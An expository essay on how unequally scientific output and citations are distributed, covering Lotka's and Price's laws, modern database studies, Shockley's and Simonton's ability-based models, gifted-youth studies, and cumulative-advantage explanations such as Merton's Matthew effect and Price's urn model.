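# Evidence that scientific output is concentrated among a few top researchers

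## Counting papers since 1926: the laws of Lotka and Price

Most scientists publish one or a few papers, while a small minority are authors on a large share of all papers and a still larger share of the most influential ones. Researchers have measured this inequality since the 1920s, in a field now called bibliometrics or scientometrics. Some attribute it to differences in ability, others to early success that brings further success. Since 2021, several writers on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend, have used the pattern to argue that a few exceptional researchers would matter more than many good ones. All these arguments start from a measurement of how unequal output is, and the result depends a good deal on what is counted.

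Productivity is the number of works a scientist produces. Impact is the influence of those works, which researchers usually measure by counting citations in later papers. Both have heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are far more common than under a normal curve, so a few cases can account for much of the total. Adult height roughly follows a normal curve, and nobody is five times as tall as the average. The mathematician Paul Erdős, by contrast, wrote or co-authored 1,475 papers, about two a month for 60 years. A typical scientist in 2015 was an author on about 2.5 papers a year, according to *Productivity of a Scientist*, the opening chapter of the textbook *The Science of Science*.

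Researchers have fitted two kinds of curve to the tail, a power law and a lognormal distribution. In a power law, the share of authors with n papers is proportional to n raised to a fixed negative power. If the power is −2, doubling the number of papers always leaves a quarter as many authors, whether the step is from 1 to 2 or from 100 to 200. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the number of papers follows a normal curve, a pattern that arises when many independent factors multiply. Its tail is heavy too, but each doubling leaves a smaller fraction of authors than the last. Telling the two apart takes a lot of data. *Productivity of a Scientist* shows a lognormal fit to more than 3 million authors in INSPECT, a database of scientific and technical literature. The physicist William Shockley had fitted the same kind of curve to laboratory staff in 1957. The earliest count covered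 far fewer authors and pointed to a power law.

### Lotka's count

In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka set out to determine "the part which men of different calibre contribute to the progress of science." He took the index of *Chemical Abstracts*, a journal of summaries, for 1907 to 1916 and counted the entries under each personal name beginning with A or B. *Lotka's Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity* (Coile, 1978) reports that he credited joint papers only to the senior author. He counted 22,934 papers by 6,891 chemists. Of these chemists, 57.9 percent had a single entry, while the Swiss biochemist Emil Abderhalden had 346.

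To take some account of quality, Lotka also counted the entries for 1,325 physicists in Felix Auerbach's *Geschichtstafeln der Physik*, a history of physics up to 1900 that listed only outstanding contributions. Of these physicists, 59.2 percent had one entry, and the highest total was 48.

He then plotted the percentage of authors against the number of papers, with both axes logarithmic. On such axes a power law is a straight line, and its slope gives the exponent. Lotka's slopes were 1.888 for the chemists and 2.021 for the physicists, close enough to 2 for him to state an inverse square law: the number of authors with n papers is about 1/n² of the number with one. In its general form Lotka's law gives the share of authors with exactly n papers as

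p(n) = n^(−a) / ζ(a)

where a is the exponent and ζ(a), the Riemann zeta function, is the sum 1 + 1/2^a + 1/3^a + … Dividing by that sum makes the shares add up to one. For a = 2 the sum is π²/6, or about 1.645, so the share with a single paper is 1/1.645, or 60.8 percent. Two papers then account for 15.2 percent of authors, three for 6.8 percent and four for 3.8 percent.

Later users sometimes kept the 1/n² and forgot the 61 percent. Coile rechecked two articles that had extended the law to new fields, one to historians of technology and the other to writers on map librarianship. The first had taken the observed number of one-paper authors as its starting point and predicted the rest from there, which takes for granted the very proportion in need of testing. With the correct formula, and only senior authors in the count, the law fails in both. Among 164 authors in the journal *Technology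 and Culture*, 76 percent had written one article, against the predicted 61. (A single journal catches only part of what anyone writes, which by itself would raise the number of one-time authors.)

Lotka wrote that the form of a distribution like the one his law describes "throws little or no light on the underlying physical relations." Many different processes can produce the same curve.

Lotka's fit leaves out the most prolific researchers, who matter most for claims about exceptional people. He fitted his line only to chemists with up to 30 papers and physicists with up to 17, because the numbers fluctuated too much beyond those points. Bensman and Smolinsky (2016), in *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity*, reconstructed what he omitted, which was 3,818 of the chemists' papers, about a sixth, and 451 of the physicists'. They also point out that a good straight-line fit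 on logarithmic axes, which Lotka and many others after him relied on, is now known to be an unreliable test for a power law.

Smolinsky (2015), in *Discrete power law with exponential cutoff and Lotka's Law*, refitted Lotka's data on chemists without leaving any of them out. A plain power law fitted by maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable, has an exponent of 1.967, even closer to 2 than Lotka's figure. But the fit improves with an exponential cutoff, which multiplies the power law by a factor that shrinks as the number of papers grows. With Smolinsky's estimates, this factor is about 0.84 at 10 papers, 0.18 at 100 and 0.0025 at 346. The test statistic comparing the two curves was 117.8, well above the 6.64 needed for significance at the 1 percent level. Smolinsky adds that even small differences produce large statistics in a sample of nearly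 7,000, and that the widest gap between the data and either curve is at one paper, not in the tail.

The counts for the most prolific chemists still support the cutoff. If the inverse-square law held exactly up to a ceiling of 346 papers, chemists with more than 30 papers would have written about 10,200 in total, but they wrote 3,818. With no ceiling, the law would predict about twelve chemists with 346 papers or more, but Lotka found one.

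Abderhalden fits neither curve. The version with the cutoff gives an expected number of only about 0.01 authors as prolific as he was. Lotka had suggested treating such cases separately. Joint work was credited to the senior author, so a total like Abderhalden's was not the product of one person.

### Price's square root

In 1963, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed what is now called Price's law: half of a field's papers come from the square root of its number of authors. In a field of 100 authors that is ten people, and in a field of 10,000 it is only 100. *A Review of Theory and Practice in Scientometrics* (2015) presents the rule as derivable from Lotka's law, but the derivation requires substantial assumptions about the most prolific author.

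Under the inverse-square law, about 0.61N/n² of a field's N authors write n papers each, which adds up to 0.61N/n papers. The field's total output is therefore 0.61N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …). This sum grows without limit, roughly as the logarithm of the number of terms. Unless there is a maximum number of papers one author can write, the expected total is infinite and "half the papers" is undefined.

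In a field of 10,000 authors, Lotka's law implies that about one person will reach 6,000 papers. (Price's *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976) models success breeding success, and its simplest case has a similar ceiling, with a top score about as large as the population.) If the top author has about 6,000 papers, the sum of 1/n up to 6,000 is about 9.3, which gives the field about 56,000 papers. Authors with about 58 or more papers each wrote half of them. There are about 100 such authors, the square root of 10,000, which matches Price's law. The square root arises because half the logarithm of a number is the logarithm of its square root.

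Six thousand papers, though, is four times what Erdős published in his lifetime. With Lotka's 6,891 chemists and their real maximum of 346 papers, the sum is only 6.4, and it takes about 290 people, down to authors with 14 papers, to account for half the output. Price's law predicts 83, but under these assumptions the top 83 would supply only about 32 percent of the papers. For the real chemists, the number needed would almost certainly be higher than 290, because the most prolific wrote much less than the inverse-square law predicts.

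The blog post *Price's law is not intensive* (2021) points out that the law is also inconsistent. If ten fields each have 10,000 authors and the same distribution of output, and Price's law holds in each, then 100 people write half the papers in every field, or 1,000 people across the ten. Combining the ten into one field of 100,000 authors changes nobody's output, but the law now implies that 316 people write half the papers. It cannot hold at both levels, and since the boundaries of a scientific field are largely a matter of convention, it is hard to say which level is the right one.

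Empirical tests have also gone against the law. Glänzel and Schubert (1985), in *Price distribution. An exact formulation of Price's "square root law"*, worked out a probability distribution that satisfies the rule exactly, but found no empirical support for it as a model of publication productivity. Paul Nicholls tested the law in 1988 and also found against it. Rousseau (2002), in *Price and Rousseau*, a message to a scientometrics mailing list, quotes the textbook he wrote with Leo Egghe, which calls the rule "too simple" and cites Nicholls and a 1976 paper that Price co-wrote. Although the law still circulates widely as a finding about science, it is best treated as a failed conjecture.

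### Shares of papers and citations today

Researchers can now use large databases instead of sampling two letters of the alphabet, as Lotka did. *Estimates of the Continuously Publishing Core in the Scientific Workforce* (Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans, 2014) covers all of Scopus, the publisher Elsevier's database, from 1996 to 2011. Of about 15.2 million author identifiers, 150,608, just under 1 percent, had publications in every one of the 16 years. These scientists were authors on 41.7 percent of all papers and on 87.1 percent of those with more than 1,000 citations (2,778 of 3,190). Their medians were 94 publications and 1,536 citations, compared with one publication and three citations for everyone else.

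Some of this contrast follows from how the group was chosen. Anyone who publishes every year for 16 years has at least 16 papers, while the comparison group includes many people who did research only briefly. Of all the identifiers, 58 percent had papers in only one year. Errors in matching names to people seem to matter less. Ioannidis and colleagues checked 20 of the continuous publishers by hand and found that each was a single real person.

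The larger difficulty is how to credit coauthored papers. *Productivity of a Scientist* reports that this core "puts out" 41.7 percent of all papers, but Ioannidis and colleagues counted every paper with a core scientist's name on it. A paper by one core scientist and nine others counts in full toward the core's share. Their averages, 122.7 papers for each core scientist and 4.9 for everyone else, can be used to correct roughly for this. They give about 18 million author credits for the core and 74 million for the rest. The core's share of credits is therefore about 20 percent, which is less than half the figure people usually quote but still a large share for 1 percent of authors.

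Suppose a laboratory head co-writes all 20 of the laboratory's papers, two with each of ten junior colleagues. Full counting gives every co-author a whole paper, so the head is credited with 100 percent of the laboratory's output. Lotka's rule gives the head all 20 papers or none, depending on who ranks as senior author. Fractional counting divides the credit for each paper by the number of authors, so the head gets half. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026) divides citations the same way, splitting each article's citations among its authors before adding up individual totals in five fields.

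Full counting adds people at the bottom as well as exaggerating the top. Lotka's chemists averaged more than three papers each, and under his rule a field can never have more authors than papers. The recent study *Global trends and thematic evolution in online consultation with digital health technologies* credits all co-authors and finds 14,660 of them on 2,426 papers. Only 309 had three or more papers, and they took part in about 24 percent of the literature, whereas Price's law predicts that 121 people would write half. Hildrun Kretschmer and Ronald Rousseau concluded in a 2001 paper, *Author inflation leads to a breakdown of Lotka's law*, that Lotka's curve stops fitting as author lists lengthen.

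Elsewhere, long author lists raise the highest paper counts. *Productivity of a Scientist* notes that laboratory technicians in some fields have their names on more than a hundred papers, though few people would credit them with the ideas. An individual's paper count today therefore differs in meaning from the one Lotka tabulated, and comparing 1916 with the present mixes changes in scientists' output with changes in who is listed as an author.

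National data show much less concentration than Price's law predicts. Kwiek and Roszka (2026), in *Top performers and top journals*, studied 144,314 Polish scientists who published between 1992 and 2021. Their earlier work on Poland had found that the top 10 percent by productivity produced about half of all output and the top 1 percent about a tenth, with little change over three decades. Kwiek had also found that the top tenth produced about half of all publications across 11 European systems. Under Price's law, a tenth of researchers would write half the papers only in a field of 100 people, whereas Polish medicine alone had more than 32,000 in the latest period.

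The 2026 study weights each paper by its journal's percentile rank, expressed as a number between zero and one and raised to the power 2.5. An article in a journal at the 95th percentile therefore counts about five times as much as one at the 50th. On this measure, the top tenth of scientists in each discipline usually account for between a third and somewhat more than half of the total. Their share is highest in fields such as pharmacology, chemical engineering and medicine, and lower in mathematics and computer science. The proportion of articles published in the most prestigious tenth of journals was typically two to three times as high for top performers as for other scientists, but the two groups differed little in the lower half of the journal ranking. Part of that gap results from the method, because the ranking of scientists already rewards publishing in prestigious journals. The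 study also uses full counting throughout, so shared papers inflate its figures in the same way.

Citations have become more concentrated over time. Mathias Wullum Nielsen and Jens Peter Andersen followed about 4 million authors for *Global citation inequality is on the rise* (2021) and found that the most-cited 1 percent received 14 percent of all citations in 2000 and 21 percent in 2015. Larger teams, big data and the merging of research fields may be part of the reason, but one of the researchers says in Aarhus University's *21 per cent of all citations go to the elite* that the link is unproven. *The Growing Divide in Scientific Attention*, by Wang, Huang and Bu (2025), reports that highly cited authors in nanoscience, chemical physics and human-computer interaction cite one another four to five times as heavily as chance would predict, and that the gap between them and everyone else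 has widened. The citation share of a group of researchers therefore reflects their citing habits as well as the quality of their work.

The inequality persists even among highly selected scientists. Frahm and Shepelyansky (2026), in *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities*, found that at leading universities, including Princeton and Cambridge, half of the scientists bring in only 3 percent of their university's citations. They also examined the articles of 15 Nobel laureates separately, including Einstein and Feynman. On average, a tenth of a laureate's articles drew 71 percent of that laureate's citations, while the less-cited half drew 2.7 percent. Differences between people cannot explain that spread, because it occurs among articles by the same person.

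## From 1957: Shockley, Simonton and explanations from ability

The concentration that Lotka and later researchers measured may come from differences between people. William Shockley, who shared the 1956 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on the transistor, made the best-known early argument for this view in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957). He argued that staff of the same laboratory published at such different rates because modest advantages multiply into very large ones.

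### Shockley's two mechanisms

Half of the about 160 people in Shockley's sample from Los Alamos, the US nuclear weapons laboratory, published nothing in four years. In *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity*, Zener (1968) describes a typical distribution from Shockley's work in which more than a third of the staff had no papers over four years and a very small fraction wrote a major part of the total.

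Brookhaven National Laboratory had about 180 staff, but Shockley fitted a lognormal distribution to only 95 of them, a number he chose by trial and error. Adjusting the sample size until a curve fits makes the fit weaker evidence for the curve. Even with 95, two men with extreme totals did not fit. Output rose about 40-fold from the lowest 10 percent of this group to the highest 5 percent. If these levels are the 10th and 95th percentiles of a lognormal distribution, each standard deviation multiplies output by about 3.5, and the top tenth write about half of the papers. The top tenth of Polish scientists in Kwiek and Roszka's work also produced about half.

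Shockley proposed two mechanisms to explain such a wide spread. One is that people differ in how many ideas they can hold in mind at once. If an invention requires combining four ideas, a person who can hold exactly four has one combination to consider, while a person who can hold six has 15 and a person who can hold eight has 70. A 50 percent larger capacity therefore gives 15 times as many chances of hitting on the invention. Shockley had no measurements of how many ideas his researchers could hold, and the model leaves out the time it takes to work through the useless combinations.

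In the other mechanism, publishing a paper depends on eight factors:

- finding a good problem
- working on it
- recognising a worthwhile result
- deciding when to stop and write up
- writing adequately
- profiting from criticism
- having the determination to submit the paper
- persisting with the changes a journal asks for

Shockley assumed that output is proportional to the product of the eight factors. A researcher who is 50 percent better than a colleague at each would then produce 1.5^8, or about 25 times as much. He also found that researchers with 10 percent higher salaries produced 30 to 50 percent more. If that relationship held at every salary level, the researcher with 25 times the output would earn only two to three times as much.

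Multiplying factors produces a lognormal curve, but one cannot tell from the curve alone what the factors are. Of Shockley's eight, finding a problem and recognising a result are plainly intellectual. Submitting a paper and persisting through revisions have more to do with temperament, and working on a problem depends partly on equipment and assistants, which laboratories distribute unevenly. The figure of 25 also applies only to someone who is better at all eight. If one researcher is 50 percent better at four of the factors and a colleague is 50 percent better at the other four, their output is the same. Large gaps in output are common only if the factors vary a great deal or if people who are strong in one tend to be strong in the others, and Shockley did not measure the factors separately.

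Shockley checked two other explanations, co-authorship and age, and concluded that neither could account for the spread. He did not consider cumulative advantage, in which past success raises the chance of more. A researcher whose first papers bring a promotion and two assistants may well publish more afterwards without being any abler. Shockley later advocated eugenics, and *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, a commentary by an ecologist, finds roots of those views in the 1957 paper.

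### Simonton and the equal-odds rule

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton developed a fuller theory that gave chance a much larger part. In *Scientific Genius* (1988) he built on "blind variation and selective retention", a model of creativity that the psychologist Donald Campbell had proposed in 1960. Sarnecka Lab (2017), a psychology blog, describes the model as essentially Darwinian, with ideas in the role of genetic mutations. A scientist combines ideas without knowing which combinations will work, and keeps the few that do. Ability affects how many ideas the scientist has to combine. If that number roughly follows a normal curve across scientists, the number of possible combinations, which grows exponentially with it, has a heavy tail. Like Shockley's first mechanism, the theory derives enormous differences in output from ordinary differences between people.

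If scientists cannot foresee which ideas will succeed, they must try more often to have more successes. Simonton's equal-odds rule is that a scientist's hits are, on average, a constant proportion of all their works. Suppose one paper in 50 is a hit. A scientist with 10 papers then has an 18 percent chance of at least one hit, and a scientist with 200 papers has a 98 percent chance, even though each paper by either scientist is equally likely to be a hit.

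Simonton drew on two kinds of evidence. Across people, scientists who publish more tend to be cited more, and the sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole found in 1973 that total output correlates even with citations to a scientist's three best papers. Within careers, scientists tend to produce their major works in the periods when they produce the most work overall. Young (2023) quotes a later finding by Liu and colleagues that any paper, from any stage of a career, is about equally likely to be its author's most cited. According to the same passage, average citations per paper fall as scientists age, so the odds of success look constant over a career when judged by a scientist's most cited paper, but not when judged by average citations.

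Chance alone could explain why prolific people have better best papers, because drawing more papers at random from the same pool raises the expected maximum. *And, not or* tested this with members of the US National Academy of Sciences. It shuffled the citation counts among each author's papers, which destroys any real link between quantity and quality. The shuffled data showed nearly the same pattern as the original, which supports Simonton's reading. It also means that a prolific scientist's one famous paper is poor evidence of unusual talent for writing them.

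Forthmann and Dumas (2022), in *Quantity and Quality in Scientific Productivity*, give the rule across people as an equation:

H = ρT + u

Here T is a scientist's total number of works, H is the number of hits (or total citations), ρ is the average hit rate, and u is the amount by which an individual departs from it. If the equation holds, the hit rate H/T should be unrelated to T, and the differences in H between scientists should widen as T grows. Forthmann and Dumas tested the equation on 50 eminent American neurosurgeons. The number of first-authored papers correlated at about 0.6 with citations and 0.86 with the number of papers cited at least once. The second correlation is high partly because cited papers are a subset of all papers. The spread in citations widened with output, as predicted. Each additional paper was associated with about 5.6 more citations at the 80th percentile of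 citations for a given output, and 1.3 more at the 20th.

The equation fitted, but the surgeons did not all have the same hit rate. A model that assumed they did predicted the data far worse than one with individual rates. Charles Elsberg, whom an earlier study had placed among the ten most creative of the 50, ranked 42nd when Forthmann and Dumas compared citations with output, and 48th on the number of cited papers. They call such people mass producers, in contrast to perfectionists, who publish rarely but almost always with high impact. Hambrick (1998) notes that Gregor Mendel published only eight papers. The rule therefore allows some scientists to be consistently better than others, as long as the better ones are not also more prolific. Forthmann and Dumas add that u reflects luck and institutional advantages as well as a researcher's capacity. The sample also included no obscure or unproductive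 surgeons, and the rule might fit less or more closely for scientists picked at random.

Vincent Larivière and Rodrigo Costas reported in *How Many Is Too Many?* (2016) that researchers who publish more generally have a larger proportion of their papers among the most cited, especially in older cohorts. Under the equal-odds rule, that proportion would not depend on how much a researcher publishes. Their result is equally consistent with ability raising both output and quality and with fame attracting citations.

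A rival psychological theory attributes great work to long practice. Simonton, in *Creative development as acquired expertise*, describes the theory's claim that the greatest creators "may have merely studied harder and longer" than their colleagues. Advocates cite the ten-year rule, that world-class work takes about a decade of intense preparation. If practice kept improving a scientist's judgement after that, the hit rate should rise over a career, but the evidence on scientists' most-cited papers shows little sign of such a rise.

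### What Simonton means by potential

If hits follow from output, the theory still has to explain why output differs. Simonton's main attempt is *Creative Productivity*, a 1997 article in *Psychological Review*. It models the number of works a person produces in year t of a career as

p(t) = [abm / (b − a)] × (e^(−at) − e^(−bt))

The parameter m is a person's initial creative potential, the number of works they would produce with unlimited time. The ideation rate, a, is how fast they turn that potential into ideas in progress, and the elaboration rate, b, is how fast they turn those ideas into finished works. A fourth parameter, the age at which the career starts, sets where the curve begins.

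Output rises quickly, peaks and then declines slowly. With a = 0.04 and b = 0.05, the peak comes about 22 years into the career whatever the value of m. At the peak, a scientist with m = 300 produces about 4.9 works a year, and one with m = 30 about 0.5. Combined with the equal-odds rule, the model predicts that people with high potential will have their first hit earlier and their last hit later than others in the same field, but will produce their best work at about the same point in their careers. If talent simply matured sooner in gifted people, the timing of all three would shift.

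The model describes the shape of career curves well, but it cannot show that ability causes the differences in their height. Researchers can't observe m directly and infer it from how much a person produces, so a scientist with generous funding and a large group would also appear to have a high m.

In a 1999 article, *Talent and Its Development*, Simonton gave an account of where potential comes from. He multiplied factors, as Shockley had, and treated talent as the product of several traits, each raised to a power that reflects its importance in the field. Three traits scored 2, 2 and 2 multiply to 8, while traits scored 4, 1 and 1 multiply to only 4, although both sets add up to 6. A score of zero on any essential trait makes the whole product zero. Exceptional talent is therefore much rarer than exceptional scores on any one trait, and a very high IQ yields little without traits such as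 persistence or interest in the subject. On this model, greater intelligence could bring far greater output by multiplying the effect of a person's other traits, but it could not make up for a missing one.

Whether talent leads to transformative work also depends on the state of the field. In a 2013 *Nature* essay, *After Einstein: Scientific genius is extinct*, Simonton argued that nobody is likely to found or overturn a discipline again, as Galileo, Newton, Darwin and Einstein did. New disciplines now tend to be hybrids of old ones, and large teams make many of the advances. He did not think scientists had become less able, and suggested that a first-rate researcher today may need more raw intelligence than a genius did during the scientific revolution, because there is so much more to learn first. He also wrote that he hoped he was wrong. On this view, what people of a given ability can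 achieve changes over time, so a count of past geniuses is an uncertain guide to what equally able people would achieve now.

### Children in the top 1 percent

Shockley and Simonton both inferred ability from output. Researchers in the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which the psychologist Julian Stanley founded in 1971, instead measured ability in childhood and then followed what the children went on to do. Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, describe SMPY as a planned 50-year study of more than 5,000 people in five cohorts. Most participants took the SAT, a US college entrance exam meant for students about to leave school, by the age of 13. The SAT is hard enough to distinguish between children who would all score near the maximum on a test designed for their age.

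Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow published the most relevant analysis in 2008, *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*. For more than 25 years, they followed 1,586 people who had scored in the top 1 percent in mathematics as children, and recorded whether each had at least one patent or scientific publication. The proportion rose with the childhood score. Higher scorers also earn more advanced degrees, which could have explained the whole result, so they compared people whose highest degree was the same. Higher scorers were still more likely to have a patent or publication, whether the degree was a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *It All Adds Up*, the same was true among people with graduate degrees from programmes ranked in the top 15.

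In *Intellectual Precocity*, Lubinski and Benbow (2021) make a broader comparison of more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1 percent of ability, whom they divided into quartiles by combined mathematical and verbal scores. In the US population, under 2 percent of people earn a doctorate, under 1 percent publish a refereed scientific article, and about 1 percent hold a patent. Participants in the lowest quartile reached these outcomes at much higher rates, and those in the highest quartile did much better again. Lubinski and Benbow conclude that there is no threshold beyond which more ability stops mattering. Stewart-Williams, in *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis*, notes that popular accounts usually put such a threshold at an IQ of 120. Wai and Brown's review of the wider literature also finds little consistent evidence for one.

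Later work studied 320 people from SMPY and 259 from a similar programme at Duke University, all of whom had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning by age 13. That is about 3.7 SD above the mean, compared with 2.3 SD for the edge of the top 1 percent. Lubinski and Benbow report that 44 percent of the SMPY group and 37 percent of the Duke group had earned doctorates. In the same order, 15 and 9 percent had patents, and 24 and 39 percent had published a peer-reviewed article. On a stricter test, 7.5 and 4.3 percent had tenure at a research-intensive university. In a 2014 follow-up of two cohorts from the whole top 1 percent, 4.1 percent had tenure at a major research university. Those cohorts were older and had had more time to earn it, so the true gap is probably larger. Even so, the figures suggest an advantage of perhaps two or three times at the very top, far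 less than Shockley's 25.

However, these outcomes mostly record whether a person has done something at all. Someone with one patent counts the same as the Duke participant who holds 43, and someone with one article counts the same as Erdős. The study therefore shows that higher scorers are more likely to contribute to science, but it cannot show how much of the concentration among scientists comes from ability. A multiplicative model could be right about total output even if a count of people with at least one paper showed only a modest effect of ability.

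Ability leaves most of the variation in scientific output unexplained. Of 563 participants in the top 1 percent who also took tests of spatial ability, 403 had neither a patent nor a refereed publication by age 48. A meta-analysis that Wai and Brown cite found that in the general population, cognitive ability correlates at only about 0.19 with creative achievement in science, which corresponds to less than 4 percent of the variance. That analysis left out gifted samples and relied heavily on self-reports, so it may understate the relationship.

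A comparison with adults whom universities had selected by ordinary means supports the same conclusion. In *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*, Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues compared 380 children from the top 1 in 10,000 with 586 graduate students at leading US programmes in mathematics, engineering and physical science. By their mid-30s the two groups were similarly successful, including in winning top tenure-track posts. Vanderbilt University's *SAT accurate predictor of future creativity and success for bright kids* (2006) reports that the early high scorers were more likely to earn higher salaries. The graduate students had already chosen science and shown they could do it, whereas many of the children went into law, business or medicine. A later study followed the graduate students for 25 years and found that those who became leaders in science and technology differed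 from the rest in interests, values and personality, and worked longer hours. Several of Shockley's eight factors are similar traits or habits.

High scores also bring opportunities. Stanley wanted to help the children as well as study them. According to Nature (2016), he began the Johns Hopkins enrichment centre as an adjunct to SMPY, and both were at first open to adolescents who scored in the top 1 percent. The writer Erik Hoel, quoted in a reader's comment on Stewart-Williams's article, has objected that 95 percent of participants in one study of the ablest group took some form of accelerated schooling. Such help could explain part of their lead over the general population. It explains differences within the top 1 percent less well, unless the highest scorers also received more or better help, which is plausible.

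Wai and Brown describe an attempt to separate the two influences. Researchers counted the science and mathematics opportunities that talented students had before college, such as advanced courses, and compared students who had many with those who had few. Students with more opportunities later earned more doctorates, patents and tenured posts, even after some adjustment for mathematical ability. However, the opportunities were not assigned at random, and the most motivated students probably sought out more of them.

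## From 1968: cumulative advantage and the tests between explanations

In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert Merton argued that eminent scientists get more recognition for a contribution than little-known scientists get for a comparable one. He called this the Matthew effect, after the Gospel verse that begins "For unto every one that hath shall be given." His main evidence was Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with American Nobel laureates. The laureates said this happened with joint papers, where readers remember the famous name, and when two people independently made the same discovery. One physicist had been annoyed as a young man when famous colleagues got credit for things he had also worked out, and he suspected that he was now getting credit for other people's ideas.

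This original effect concerns credit, which concentrates output only if it also helps scientists do more research. Merton described several ways it does. A well-known name gets a paper read, which matters because any one chemist read only about half of 1 percent of the articles in chemistry journals. Recognition brings better facilities, and research centres with a record of success get more money and attract the most promising students. Six universities awarded 22 percent of American doctorates in the physical and biological sciences, but 69 percent of those that went to future Nobel laureates. Of 55 American laureates, 34 had worked as young scientists under earlier laureates.

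Universities that are good at spotting talent would produce the same figures, and Merton thought the leading universities did identify exceptional people early. He described the laureates as unusually self-confident and good at choosing problems. He also reported that the physicist Lord Kelvin had a part in at least 32 discoveries that others made independently, and that it took 30 other men to contribute what he did alone.

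### Price's urns

In 1976 Price showed how much inequality feedback could produce without differences in talent. In his model, each of 10,000 scientists has an urn holding one red ball and one black ball. Balls are drawn from one urn at a time. Each red ball counts as a success for the scientist and goes back with an extra red one. The first black ball ends the draws from that urn, and play moves to the next.

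The chance of drawing red is 1/2 at first, 2/3 after one success and 3/4 after two. The chance of at least n successes is therefore

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1)

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. Of N urns, N/(n + 1) are expected to reach n successes or more. Half of the 10,000 never have a success, while about 100 reach 99 or more and about ten reach 999 or more. The expected number with exactly n successes is N/((n + 1)(n + 2)), which for large n is close to N/n². A tail like Lotka's can thus arise among scientists who are identical in ability.

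The model fits Lotka's data better for authors with only a few papers if each urn starts with one red ball and two black ones, and if every author is assumed to have at least one paper. Two-thirds of authors then stop at one paper, a sixth at two and a fifteenth at three, close to Lotka's proportions. But only about two authors in 10,000 reach 100 papers, compared with 100 in 10,000 in the simplest version. The top author among Lotka's 6,891 chemists would be expected to have about 117 papers, but Abderhalden had 346. Price suggested a setting between the two versions, which gives a maximum of about 3,400 papers among a million authors. He put the actual record at 3,904, by the entomologist T.D.A. Cockerell.

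Authors in this model differ in when they stop publishing. Price considered that realistic, since his work with Gürsey had found that authors differ less in how fast they publish than in how long they continue. The model treats stopping as bad luck, which past success makes less likely, but real scientists also leave because they dislike research or are not very good at it.

When Price applied the theory to citations, he found that feedback alone could not explain how any paper becomes famous. At the rate he estimated, a paper needs about 14 citations before it attracts one new citation a year, which is too slow. He concluded that other scientists judge a paper soon after it appears, and that the size of this first burst of citations must be a measure of its "quality". After that, citations grow in proportion to the number a paper already has, so feedback preserves the initial ratio between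 papers. A paper that starts with ten citations keeps five times as many as one that starts with two.

### Why the shape of the curve cannot settle the cause

Suppose all scientists start by publishing 0.1 papers a year, and each paper raises its author's rate by another 0.1. After 24 years they average ten papers each. About 9 percent have none, and just under 1 percent have 50 or more.

An alternative model assumes that success has no effect. Each scientist publishes at a constant rate for life, and the rates follow an exponential distribution with an average of about 0.42 papers a year. After 24 years the average is again ten papers, 9 percent of scientists have none, and just under 1 percent have 50 or more. The two models give exactly the same distribution of papers.

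Both are cases of the negative binomial distribution. Feedback produces this distribution when everyone starts alike and each success raises the rate of further successes by the same amount. Fixed differences between people also produce it when their rates follow a gamma distribution, a family that includes the exponential. Following individuals over time does not automatically separate the two explanations. In both of these imaginary populations, the people who publish most in their first decade also tend to publish most in their second, either because their early papers helped them or because they were faster all along.

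Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (2017), nevertheless inferred mechanisms from the shapes of output distributions. They fitted seven distributions to 229 samples of individual output, covering about 625,000 people in occupations from film directing to grocery checking. They linked each type of curve to one mechanism: a pure power law to rare, unpredictable jumps in output, a lognormal curve to feedback between past and future output, and an exponential tail to steady gains that are larger for some people than for others. Three-quarters of the samples had exponential tails, so they concluded that steady but unequal gains were probably the main cause in most cases.

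The two imaginary populations are a counterexample to this method. Both have exponential tails, so it would attribute both to steady, unequal gains, although feedback is the only source of inequality in the first. Price's urns produce a power law from feedback, while Shockley's eight factors produce a lognormal curve without feedback. Joo and colleagues accept that several mechanisms may operate at once and aim only to identify the dominant one, but the method fails even in the first population, where only one operates. *Cumulative Advantage* (2015), an earlier paper from Aguinis's group, also used 229 datasets on about 625,000 people and attributed their heavy tails to cumulative advantage.

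Finding a similar curve across many fields also does little to distinguish between the explanations. Petersen, Wang and Stanley (2009), in *Methods for measuring the citations and productivity of scientists*, divided citations among co-authors and adjusted for each paper's journal and year. Careers within six leading journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, still had similar heavy tails, so giving every co-author full credit for joint papers cannot be the whole cause of the inequality. They suggested that competition might be the driving force, which is plausible, but the winners could be either the ablest scientists or those who had won before.

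### Inequality over a career

If early success makes later success more likely, scientists who start out nearly equal should become less equal over their careers. Allison and Stewart tested this in *Productivity Differences Among Scientists* (1974) with a survey of American scientists. The survey covered 1,947 people in biology, mathematics, chemistry and physics, according to Mittermeir and Knorr in *Scientific productivity and accumulative advantage*. Allison and Stewart grouped them by years since the doctorate and calculated a Gini index for each group, which is 0 if everyone has the same output and approaches 1 if one person has it all. Inequality in publications and citations was substantially higher in the older groups. In their abstract, Allison and Stewart claim support for the hypothesis among chemists, physicists and mathematicians. The trend was weakest in biology.

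The survey compared older and younger scientists at a single point in time, so the groups may have differed from the start. Mittermeir and Knorr also point out that 11 percent of the sample were no longer doing research. Older administrators who publish nothing, and laboratory heads who are named on everything their laboratories publish, would both raise inequality in the older groups.

Their own data came from 4,057 scientists in six European countries. At first, inequality seemed to fall with experience, because many beginners had not published anything yet. Once they removed everyone with no publications in the previous three years, the Gini index rose from 0.25 for people with up to two years' experience to 0.35 at six to seven years, then fell slightly to 0.30 after 22 years. But this also removed any scientists whom early failure had discouraged from publishing, and the theory predicts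 that such people exist.

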